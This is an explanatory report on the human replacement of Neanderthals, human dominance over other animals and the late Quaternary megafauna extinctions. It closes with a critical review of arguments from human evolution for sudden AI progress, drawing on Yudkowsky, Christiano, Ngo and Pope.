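Most small introductions fail, and the early migrations of modern humans out of Africa may have failed for ordinary reasons. In Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model, if a single modern human band establishes itself among 100 bands, its descendants have about a 1% chance of taking over. Many of the early migrants probably left Africa when wetter periods made the Sahara and Arabia passable. When the deserts dried out again, they would have cut the migrants off from reinforcements.

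Some of the migrants' genes survived in Neanderthals, which probably explains why the old Altai Neanderthal had some modern human ancestry. Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes also seem to have come from early relatives of modern humans. The migrants contributed genes to the Neanderthals but did not replace them, and most of what remained of the migrants disappeared when the Neanderthals died out.

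Hallett and colleagues argue that the later migration succeeded because people in Africa had begun to use a wider range of habitats from about 70,000 years ago. This expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago. People moved further into the forests of West and Central Africa and then into drier parts of the Sahara and the Sahel. They began to live in places with sparser vegetation and larger differences between summer and winter temperatures.

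A changing climate could have produced this pattern by spreading the conditions people already preferred across more of Africa. To test this, the researchers compared a statistical model in which only the climate changes with one in which people's preferences can change too. Because recent sites outnumber old ones, they drew 100 samples with a similar number of records from every period. The model with changing preferences was clearly better in 91 of them. A second climate reconstruction gave much the same result.

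The early records are sparse. Before 78,000 years ago, each time step contains between zero and eight occupations on average, so people may have used forests earlier without leaving any site that archaeologists have found and dated. Hallett and colleagues also caution that a wider niche does not necessarily mean a larger population, since deserts support few people. They think the wider niche may have brought separate groups into contact more often.

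No single invention clearly explains the change. Complex weapons and signs of symbolic behaviour are older than 70,000 years in Africa, so the earlier migrants cannot have lacked either. Shipton proposes that very small stone tools made the difference, typically made from flakes less than 2 centimetres long. They appear abruptly at Panga ya Saidi, a cave on the Kenyan coast, about 68,000 years ago. Similar tools appear in Yemen by about 55,000 years ago, in India by 48,000 and in Australia around the same time. People could have used them as arrow tips, as parts of larger tools, or to shave and mark their skin to show which group they belonged to.

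These tools may have helped the later migrants, but they do not seem to have been a decisive advantage everywhere, because people in parts of Africa lasted a long time without them. The tools reached Border Cave in South Africa only about 43,000 years ago and Shum Laka in Cameroon about 32,000 years ago.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

A constant advantage does not fit the whole history. If modern humans had always had even a 1% advantage in the Levant, and had competed with Neanderthals there continuously, the stand-off should have ended within 20,000 years. But a 1% advantage is too small to explain the final replacement. To go from 1% to 99% of the population in 5,000 years, or 200 generations, modern humans would have needed an advantage of nearly 5%. Either the balance between the two species changed, or something that had kept them apart no longer did.

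How the replacement unfolded is more informative than how long it took. When both sides are equal in the border model, the border wanders, and Neanderthals often push deep into modern human territory before they lose. When modern humans have odds of 55:45, Neanderthals almost never push that deep. Shultz and colleagues therefore count the lack of Neanderthal bones and tools in Africa as evidence of a modern human advantage. Africans today have a little Neanderthal DNA, but most of it seems to have come from modern humans who returned from Eurasia.

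They also point out that modern humans replaced three other groups: Neanderthals, Denisovans (relatives of the Neanderthals in Asia) and archaic people in Africa. If each side had an even chance, modern humans would win all three contests one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. It also leaves out the earlier migrations, in which modern humans lost.

Kolodny and Feldman suggest looking for places where modern humans became fairly common and then declined, since they probably did not have a strong advantage there at the time. The early Levant may be an example. Another is Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southern France, where a layer about 54,000 years old contains a modern human child's tooth and lies between layers that Neanderthals left. One small group at one site could fail even with a large advantage, but the Levant evidence suggests that such reversals were common before about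 50,000 years ago. Afterwards, modern humans seem to have replaced Neanderthals without further reversals.

A wider niche, a culture that supported more people, and resistance to Neanderthal diseases could each explain why modern humans eventually replaced Neanderthals. All three would produce a long stand-off followed by a fairly quick replacement, so this sequence cannot show which was responsible. Evidence of dense modern human populations before the replacement would favour the cultural explanation, in which culture and population size reinforced each other. Population densities rose between two- and tenfold in many parts of Europe, but this happened during the replacement and in the 10,000 years after it. Kolodny and Feldman argue that the new art and tools of that period may have resulted from the expansion of modern humans. In the Levant, the two species' tools were indistinguishable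 just before that expansion.

The wider niche has the best support, because the evidence for it is independent of the replacement. But Hallett and colleagues compared modern humans only with their own ancestors. Neanderthals also lived in a wide range of climates, from the Mediterranean coast to Siberia. Only a similar reconstruction of the Neanderthal niche could show whether modern humans had become more flexible than Neanderthals.

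## How humans came to dominate other animals

Modern humans replaced the Neanderthals only after a long stand-off, and they took even longer to outnumber other large animals. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) estimates that 70,000 years ago, when the species was already about 230,000 years old, there were perhaps a few hundred thousand humans. That is roughly the number of chimpanzees, an endangered species, alive today. Chimpanzees are also more genetically diverse than humans, which suggests that their ancestors had the larger breeding population over the long run.

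People 70,000 years ago could already do things that no chimpanzee can, such as control fire and fit stone points to spears. Either these abilities still gave humans only a small advantage, or they gave a large one but something kept the population from growing. Population figures alone can't show which is true, because a population that has filled its habitat stops growing however capable its members are.

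### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Researchers can't test people who lived 70,000 years ago, but they can compare living apes with children too young to have learned much from others. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes a battery of 16 physical and social tasks. The physical tasks included remembering where a reward was hidden, telling which of two amounts was larger and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution.

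The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social trials, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape about 35%. The gap was widest in social learning. When an experimenter showed them how to get a reward out of a tube, most of the children copied the method and hardly any of the apes did.

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann and colleagues concluded their results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. If humans did, the children should have outperformed the great apes on both physical and social tasks.

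But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The near-tie is therefore evidence of where human children start, but very weak evidence of how adults compare. The tests may also miss important differences in physical reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller, did about as well as apes. If the battery can't distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weaker evidence that their abilities are similar.

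The social gap is better evidence because the same test battery found a large difference there. That result may still exaggerate the difference in ability, because the children, unlike the apes, watched a member of their own species. Chimpanzees also understand more about others than researchers once thought. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object was hidden, even though the chimpanzees knew it was no longer there.

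### Skills that no one could invent alone

An advantage in copying can matter a great deal because its effects build up. In cumulative culture, each generation learns most of what the previous one knew and adds a little, until people have skills that none of them could have invented in a lifetime. *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, two explorers who starved in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived well in the same country, partly on a fern called nardoo. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it seems to have made it safe. The explorers ate plenty of nardoo without following all the steps, and they grew steadily weaker.

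A simple calculation shows how much accurate copying matters. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of the skills it inherits and invents n new ones. The number of skills then levels off at

n / (1 − f).

If each generation invents one skill and keeps half of the old ones, the total levels off at two. If it keeps 90%, the total levels off at ten, and if it keeps 99%, at 100. Improving retention by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, eventually gives people ten times as many skills. But at 99%, a group starting from nothing needs about 69 generations, or 1,700 years, to get halfway to its final total.

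Chimpanzees have traditions too, but these seem to build up very little. Archaeologists in Ivory Coast found stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts about 4,300 years ago, and the stones look much like the ones chimpanzees use there now.

The rival view is that humans came to dominate other animals mainly through individual intelligence. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people can invent a trap or a poison within one lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, while their prey need many generations to evolve a defence. In his account, language and cooperation evolved along with this reasoning and made it more useful.

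Chimpanzees raised in human homes learned very little of the culture around them, which is good evidence that culture alone does not explain how humans came to dominate other animals. The brain's energy use also supports this. Klotz notes that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, and natural selection is unlikely to have kept an organ that uses so much energy unless it helped individuals survive.

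The main evidence against this view is that people can improve a tool without understanding how it works. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked students to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each student passed the best settings on to the next. After five students the wheels were faster, but the last students understood the physics no better than the first. This was an easy case, though, because every student could measure the result at once. A hunter who changes the recipe for an arrow poison may not find out for weeks whether the change helped.

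The timing of human expansion somewhat favours culture over individual ability as the explanation. Human brains were about as large 300,000 years ago as they are now, but humans' great expansion came much later. However, the shape of the brain kept changing until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so individual ability may also have improved late. Most likely, a difference between the minds of individual humans and those of other animals made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the growing gap between people and other animals.

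### How sudden was it?

People began to use a wider range of habitats about 70,000 years ago, spread across the world after about 50,000 years ago, and started farming about 12,000 years ago. The population was still only about 5 million in 8000 BCE, according to Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022). It reached a billion around 1800. The table shows the population's average doubling time in each period, assuming there were 300,000 people 70,000 years ago.

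| Period | World population | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 to 10,000 years ago | 300,000 to 5 million | 15,000 years |
| 10,000 years ago to 1800 | 5 million to 1 billion | 1,300 years |
| 1800 to 2026 | 1 billion to 8.3 billion | 74 years |

The first figure is a rough guess. If there were already a million people 70,000 years ago, the doubling time in the first period was about 26,000 years, which makes the later acceleration even greater.

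The human population's doubling time became 200 times shorter because people kept finding ways to get more food from the same land and, later, to keep more of their children alive. If their advantage had been constant, the doubling time would have stayed as it was in the first period, and the population would have needed about 218,000 years to grow from 300,000 to 8.3 billion.

Here too, whether the change counts as sudden depends on where you start measuring and what timescale you use. Nearly nine-tenths of the present human population has been added since 1800. That period is less than 0.1% of the history of the species and about 2% of the time since farming began, but it spans nine generations. If you start with the growth of the brain, which roughly tripled in size over two to three million years, the underlying ability changed extremely slowly.

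Population size is also only one measure of dominance. Most of the world's largest land animals had disappeared by the time there were 5 million people, so humans had an enormous influence on other animals long before the human population was large.

### The loss of the large animals

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, every inhabited continent lost large mammals. The losses were lightest in Africa, where humans evolved, and heaviest in places that no human species had reached before. The following figures, from Our World in Data, cover genera of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms. A genus counts as lost if it disappeared from the continent, even if it survived elsewhere.

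| Continent | Genera lost | Modern humans arrived (years ago) | Main losses (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 (21%) | evolved there | spread out, some in the past 12,000 |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 (35%) | 48,000–40,000 (Europe) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 (north) |
| North America | 34 of 47 (72%) | 20,000–12,000 | 15,600–11,500 |
| South America | 50 of 60 (83%) | 16,000–8,000 | 12,000–8,000 |
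| Australia | 14 of 16 (88%) | 65,000–44,000 | 50,000–40,000 |

The contrast is smaller when the count includes smaller animals. South America lost about 39% of its plant-eating species over 10 kilograms and Africa about 18%, according to *The complex interaction between mammalian herbivores, climate, soil and fire*. The largest animals had the heaviest losses almost everywhere. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 plant-eating species weighing a tonne or more, of which 11 survived.

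Hunting would produce this pattern because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a population of giant plant-eaters can grow by at most 5% a year, roughly the rate for elephants. If people kill 6% of the animals every year, the population shrinks by 1% a year, and a million animals are gone in about 1,400 years. A deer population that can grow by 30% a year would easily survive the same hunting. Hunters could therefore wipe out a large species without being numerous or wasteful, as long as they killed slightly more animals than it could replace for a long time. Like the snakes on Guam, they could live on other food while the last of their large prey disappeared.

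Svenning and colleagues discuss several reasons why Africa lost less. Its animals had lived with human hunters for a very long time and may have evolved ways to cope, such as breeding faster. The most vulnerable species may have died out before the period in the table. Diseases that had evolved alongside humans may also have kept human numbers in Africa down.

People may not have caused the earlier losses in Africa. SciTechDaily's *Africa's Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,327 fossil records covering 23 million years, which found that Africa's giant plant-eaters began to decline millions of years before anyone could hunt them. The paper itself, *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, reports that these animals were less prone to extinction than smaller species but rarely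 split into new species to replace the ones that died out.

### Hunting or climate

The extinctions overlapped with the last ice age and its end, so researchers have argued for two centuries about whether people or the climate caused them. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) examined 360 papers and found that 23% mainly blamed people, 23% mainly blamed the climate, 20% blamed both, and most of the rest named no main cause. The results varied greatly by field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers favoured people as the cause and 17% favoured climate. In journals of Quaternary science, which studies the ice ages, 31% favoured climate and 15% favoured people.

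The evidence favours people as the main cause of the extinctions of large animals worldwide. Svenning and colleagues point out that earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not kill large animals disproportionately. Relatives of elephants had survived many changes of climate over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America. The extinctions also happened at different times in different places, as we would expect if they followed the spread of people. Madagascar lost its giant birds about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago, when there was no major change in climate.

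*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared extinctions of large animals across 229 countries and regions. Losses were heaviest where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive and lightest in sub-Saharan Africa. The amount of climate change explained far less of the pattern and mattered mainly in Eurasia.

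The genes of surviving animals provide separate evidence. An animal inherits two copies of most of its DNA, and in a small population the two copies tend to share a more recent ancestor, so they differ less. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used such differences to estimate the past population sizes of 139 large species. They fitted a model of how population size varied with climate from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict later populations. The predictions were good until about 75,000 years ago, then became steadily worse as populations fell far below them. Of 32 models that used climate, human arrival or both, the most accurate used only human arrival.

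But that model lets each species' numbers follow a curve after people arrive, so it would also fit a decline that began at the same time for some other reason. The dates are also a problem, because declines steepened on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, yet according to the table, people reached the Americas only within the past 20,000 years. Genetic dates are imprecise, and some American species, such as elk, came from Eurasia fairly recently, but the mismatch weakens the case that people caused the declines there.

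North America is also where the case for climate is strongest. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, estimated the numbers of people and large animals over time by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. Animal numbers fell when the climate cooled and had no relationship with human numbers. Critics replied that no accurate measure of either population exists for the period, and Stewart and colleagues answered them in 2022. Even if the measure is sound, the result counts mainly against the idea that rapid human population growth caused the extinctions. A small, steady population of hunters could drive a slow-breeding species extinct without any correlation between human and animal numbers.

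Researchers still dispute the direct evidence of hunting. Dolan (2026), in *Archaeologists tallied bones at 50 Ice Age sites across the Americas*, reports that people between 14,000 and 11,600 years ago relied overwhelmingly on mammoths, giant sloths and other huge plant-eaters for food. But they may not have killed all the animals they ate. Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026) describes research suggesting that some stone tools found beside mammoth remains came from people scavenging carcasses. Australia has no known kill sites, and *Australia's First Peoples* shows that one of the few supposed signs of butchery there, a cut in an extinct kangaroo's bone, was probably made after the bone had dried out or fossilized.

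Climate change and humans may have acted together to cause the extinctions in the north. *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer model in which the coldest part of the ice age reduced the habitat of mammoths, giant sloths and other large animals, and the spread of modern humans then drove them to extinction. A change in climate may have similarly helped Poland's early dinosaurs.

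### What people outweigh and what outweighs them

People weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and their livestock about 630 million, according to Lior Greenspoon and colleagues in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023). Wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild sea mammals about 40 million. People therefore outweigh wild land mammals about 20 to one, and livestock outweigh them about 30 to one.

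This imbalance is recent. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, partly because of whaling, while the human and domestic total has grown more than fivefold.

People make up a tiny share of the world's living matter. Most of it is plants, and Klotz cites an estimate of 70 billion tonnes of carbon for bacteria. People contain about 0.06 billion tonnes, less than a thousandth as much. But people control more of the living world than their weight suggests. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues (2013) estimated that people take or prevent about a quarter of the yearly plant growth on land through farming, forestry, fires and building. By this report's definition, humans have taken over the role of large land animals, but not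 the roles of plants or microbes.

Many species have also gained from human success. Rats, house sparrows and wheat live in far more places than they could have reached alone. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, but well over a billion of its domestic descendants are alive today. Some wild animals have recovered. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's beavers have increased by more than 16,000% since the early 1960s and its wolves by more than 1,800%, largely because people now tolerate them.

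### Will it last?

Klotz accepts that humans dominate other large animals but argues that nobody has shown that general intelligence is a good long-term strategy. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted for 450 million years with little change in form. Large brains can also make a species more vulnerable. Large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, although birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in a given year. In past mass extinctions, survival depended on traits such as small size and a flexible diet, and there is no sign that intelligence helped.

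His most distinctive claim is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' survival, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. He concludes that people should be more cautious about building it into machines, even machines that share human goals.

Some of these comparisons are unfair to humans. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, while a typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. No animal alive during the past mass extinctions could have stored food for years or deflected an asteroid, so those events did not test general intelligence, as Klotz partly concedes. Humans are also not the only organisms to damage their own prospects. Cyanobacteria may have limited their own growth by producing oxygen, and Haldane showed that selection for better weapons can reduce a species' population.

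Extinct human species give Klotz more support than horseshoe crabs do. *Homo erectus* had a smaller brain than *Homo sapiens* but lasted well over a million years, several times as long as we have so far. Neanderthals died out even though their brains were as large as ours.

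## Arguments from human evolution to sudden AI progress

People who expect AI to advance suddenly often point to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Their argument has four steps.

1. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains.
2. Humans achieve enormously more than chimpanzees.
3. A modest improvement in a mind can therefore cause a huge jump in what it achieves.
4. AI could jump in the same way, perhaps with little warning.

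### From an analogy to a theory of thresholds

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the argument. His essay *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who know the universe's whole history but have only just seen intelligent life. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer suspects "discontinuous returns on brain complexity" and suggests several causes. For example, early learning might compound, or a single missing part might separate a limited mind from a far more capable one. When a reader asked how this was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was a surface analogy and said it proved nothing.

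Yudkowsky went further in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked how much evolution gained from each improvement to the brain. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. But our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are now about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. He concluded that better brain design had made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that AI systems able to improve their own design might see similar returns.

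This is good evidence that cleverer hominids left more descendants, but weaker evidence that they were much cleverer. If hominids competed mainly by outwitting one another, a tiny difference in ability could have made a large difference to how many descendants each left. Yudkowsky accepts this for one case, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems smartest.

The current version of the argument appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. A slight difference in the uranium can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If every 100 neutrons lead to 99 in the next round, only 0.004% of the original number remain after 1,000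 rounds. If they lead to 101, the number grows about 21,000-fold.

Culture could have a threshold of this kind. Suppose each generation keeps 97% of the previous generation's skills and combines old ideas to add new skills equal to 2% of the previous total. The stock of skills then shrinks by 1% per generation. If each generation keeps 99% instead, the stock grows by 1% per generation and doubles about every 70 generations.

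Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI might cross a threshold when developers supply a missing ability, such as long-term memory or continual learning. AI might also cross one when it becomes good enough to build better AI, which then builds better AI still. They think AI will probably cross such thresholds, but their claim that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on that. A jump matters to them mainly because it would leave people less time to react.

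### How different are the brains?

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, though the human prefrontal cortex is more developed. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement describes the human brain as basically a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. But in 2013 Yudkowsky gave a good reason to think that size explains little of the gap in intelligence. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of humans, had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. He attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Elephant brains are about three times as heavy as ours, which supports his view.

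This distinction matters for AI because developers can increase a model's size far more easily than they can invent a better design. According to the supplement, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is about five quadruplings. The models became far more useful, but the research organisation METR found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete followed a fairly smooth exponential curve. So quadrupling a model's size does not reliably produce a jump like the one from apes to humans, though it might with a different design.

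The change in design was not necessarily small either. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Humans and chimpanzees have been separate for roughly 300,000 generations, enough for about 340 such mutations to spread one after another, and many more could have spread at the same time. These mutations are few compared with everything needed to build a brain, but they amount to much more than one lucky insight.

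### What one brain can do alone

The second step of the argument compares what humans and chimpanzees achieve, but no human achieves much without learning from others. Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty in 2013. If writing or a larger population explains part of the gap, better brains explain less of it. The ability to accumulate knowledge might also be a threshold that a species crosses only once. If so, AI that already has access to human knowledge could not repeat the gain.

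He offered two replies. First, people may be barely past the threshold, since they pass on skills slowly and imperfectly through speech and writing. AI systems could copy complete skills between them, or make thousands of copies of their best thinker. Second, a one-time gain would not easily explain why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. The repeated acceleration of human population growth also suggests that more than one invention could speed up growth.

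A point that Yudkowsky himself makes weakens the first reply. Going from no accumulation to a little might multiply a group's achievements far more than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. AI systems that share skills perfectly could therefore have a large advantage over people and still fall well short of another jump like the human one.

He also thinks that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He is probably right, so the individual mind matters. But a better mind was only one of the conditions for the human jump, so we can't infer from the size of the jump how much better the mind was.

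### What was evolution selecting for?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, makes the best-known objection to the third step in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution was not selecting them for it. A chimpanzee's success depends mostly on other things, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science or at building up culture could have gone unused for millions of years. When human ancestors began to benefit from these abilities, selection began to favour the abilities more, and they improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, aim for useful systems all along, so they should find such improvements one at a time.

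A reader's comment on a later essay about the debate draws an analogy to someone who has studied physics for years and learns abstract algebra very quickly when their research requires it. A graph of their skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because they hadn't been trying to learn it before.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He predicts that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He also gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

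In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that evolution reached humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape. The genes that helped people chip handaxes and outwit one another were also enough for metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that, whatever evolution was selecting for, some small changes to a mind must produce very broad ability, and that AI developers could come across such a change. He conceded that the path to general ability should look somewhat different when people aim for it from the start.

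This reply shows that such changes exist, but not that developers will find one before they have made most of the same gains in smaller steps. Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that this version will already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier versions but doubts that they will have much effect. Similarly, a nearly critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one, and it produced almost no power.

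The bacteria that evolved to use citrate in Lenski's laboratory support both sides. A weak form of the ability came first, as Christiano would expect, but its 1% advantage had little visible effect until improved versions took over the flask. AI developers would probably notice a 1% improvement sooner than natural selection spread this one, because they measure performance deliberately, but they might still not see where it could lead.

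Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asks in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* whether human progress would really have been smoother if evolution had selected for culture earlier. He considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture.

- Culture may be of little use until an animal is good at other things. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten of them on average before it is lost. At 95% it passes through about 20. Earlier selection for culture would then have achieved little in animals that copied poorly.
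- Culture may have been useful all along but hard to select for, because a teacher's effort mainly helps others. This would support Christiano.
- Skills such as language may simply be complicated and slow to evolve.

Ngo gave these explanations 40%, 45% and 15% respectively, and called the figures very rough. He and his critics discuss testing the explanations by breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation and seeing whether they improve steadily. Nobody can run this experiment, so this part of the dispute may never be settled.

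He also doubts that developers will always pursue the most valuable improvements. They might spend years on the wrong approach while computers get faster, and then advance very quickly when they find the right one. Commenters replied that developers don't need much foresight as long as they keep judging systems by their usefulness. But this leads them to a better design only if each step towards it is itself useful. Thousands of people are trying to make today's leading kind of model slightly better, so a big improvement to it is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. A sudden jump seems more likely to come from an approach that few people are working on.

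### Learning that died with each animal

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed the fourth step in 2023. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes are passed on. Pope argues that humans took off because culture fixed this enormous waste, and that AI training has no such waste to fix. In his illustration, a brain makes two small updates a second, or more than a billion in 20 years, while evolution makes one update to the genes per generation. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of each brain's updates, it adds over 100,000 per generation to evolution's one.

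Developers also train most new models from scratch, but they waste far less by doing so, because each leading model uses much more computing than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so developers would gain little even if they could reuse all of that work. If each uses four times as much, the figure is 33%, which is still far below a factor of 100,000.

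*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Some other animals also pass on what they learn. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, and chimpanzees have been cracking nuts with stones for thousands of years. If preserving learned skills was such an easy gain, Pope has to explain why many species began to do it and only one took off. The most likely answer is that only humans copied accurately enough for skills to accumulate, which brings back the idea of a threshold.

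According to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope also goes too far when he says human evolution should play no part in AI forecasts. If we had to ignore every historical case whose cause we understood and could not find in AI, we would discard most historical comparisons. This objection is fair, but knowing the cause should still reduce the weight we give the comparison. If a town flooded because its dam broke, we can learn little from the flood about the risk to a town without a dam.

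So it matters whether AI has stored-up gains of its own. Continual learning is the best candidate. An AI model can learn a lot during a long task, but it usually loses most of this when the task ends, much as an animal's learning disappears at death. Pope's comparison of training runs doesn't cover this loss. If millions of copies of a model could keep and share what they learned at work, the model might improve much faster than it does now. Many cooperating agents might be another source of gains, if they could divide up work and exchange skills better than people do.

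Developers have already collected some of these gains by letting models save notes between tasks and by training new models on records of past use. Models also begin with much of human knowledge, unlike the first humans. A very good method of continual learning could still speed up progress considerably, but it would cause a sudden jump only if it worked well almost as soon as someone invented it. Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems take over AI research, but he thinks human evolution is no evidence for this.

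### Could we have seen anything else?

Even if intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, anyone who asks how hard it is must live on a planet where it evolved. The existence of humans therefore doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses this problem, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom.

Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes ten or even a hundred hours on average. A few lockpickers will be lucky enough to open all five. Their successes will be scattered across the five hours, and the hundred-hour lock will seem to have taken no longer than the ten-hour one. Steps toward intelligence that were this hard should likewise be spread across the Earth's history, so two of them are unlikely to be very close together.

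Suppose there were five hard steps in a period of five billion years. The chance that any particular one took less than 6 million years, roughly the time since humans and chimpanzees separated, is

1 − (1 − 6/5,000)⁵,

or about 0.6%. The last step from apes to humans was therefore probably not one of the hard ones, although the origin of life or of complex cells may have been. This answers the objection that the short time from ape to human was extraordinary luck. It does not show how large a gain in ability the step produced.

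A simpler selection effect weakens the argument more. People discuss the human lineage because it took off. Elephants, dolphins and crows also evolved impressive minds, but none of them did. If you pick the one dramatic success from many lineages, you will overestimate how often a better brain leads to a jump.

Yudkowsky argues that if improvements in intelligence had become harder and harder for evolution, other species should have had time to nearly catch up with humans. He takes the lack of close rivals as evidence that improvements did not become harder in this way. But *Homo sapiens* did have close competitors until about 40,000 years ago, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, and it has none today partly because it replaced them.

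### How large are the steps in AI?

The size of past improvements in AI is more direct evidence than comparisons with apes. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compiles 935 results from ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of an AI model and measure how its performance changes. The results come from 161 papers published between 2014 and 2024. In 568 of them, researchers removed a whole component, which made performance worse in 68% of cases, made little difference in 19% and improved it in 13%.

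The 13% is the share of existing parts whose removal improved a model's performance, not the share of new ideas that work. Spiro compares it with the 1% to 6% of mutations that are beneficial in various organisms, and attributes the difference to researchers' ability to choose promising changes.

The figure is doubtful even as a measure of removals. Spiro collected 140 results by hand and had a language model extract the other 795. According to the paper, the hand-collected results were all removals, and none improved performance. So about 17% of the removals that the language model extracted must have helped. Spiro attributes this to the language model also picking up substitutions, but the 568 cases are supposed to contain only removals. The language model may have made mistakes, or the hand-picked landmark papers may describe models whose developers had already taken out the useless parts.

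The effects vary widely in size. Very large ones are much more common than in a bell curve, and most of them are harmful. A part can become vital even if adding it didn't cause a huge jump, because the rest of the system can come to depend on it later. For example, removing an animal's heart kills it, even though hearts evolved gradually. Developers similarly build the rest of a model around its most important components.

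The collection is also poorly suited to finding rare large steps. If one component in 1,000 made a transformative difference, a sample of 568 would contain none of them 57% of the time. Spiro discarded five results in which performance changed by more than five times its original value, assuming that they were errors. They probably were, but this rule would also have discarded a real jump of that size. The experiments also leave out improvements that come from more data or computing power.

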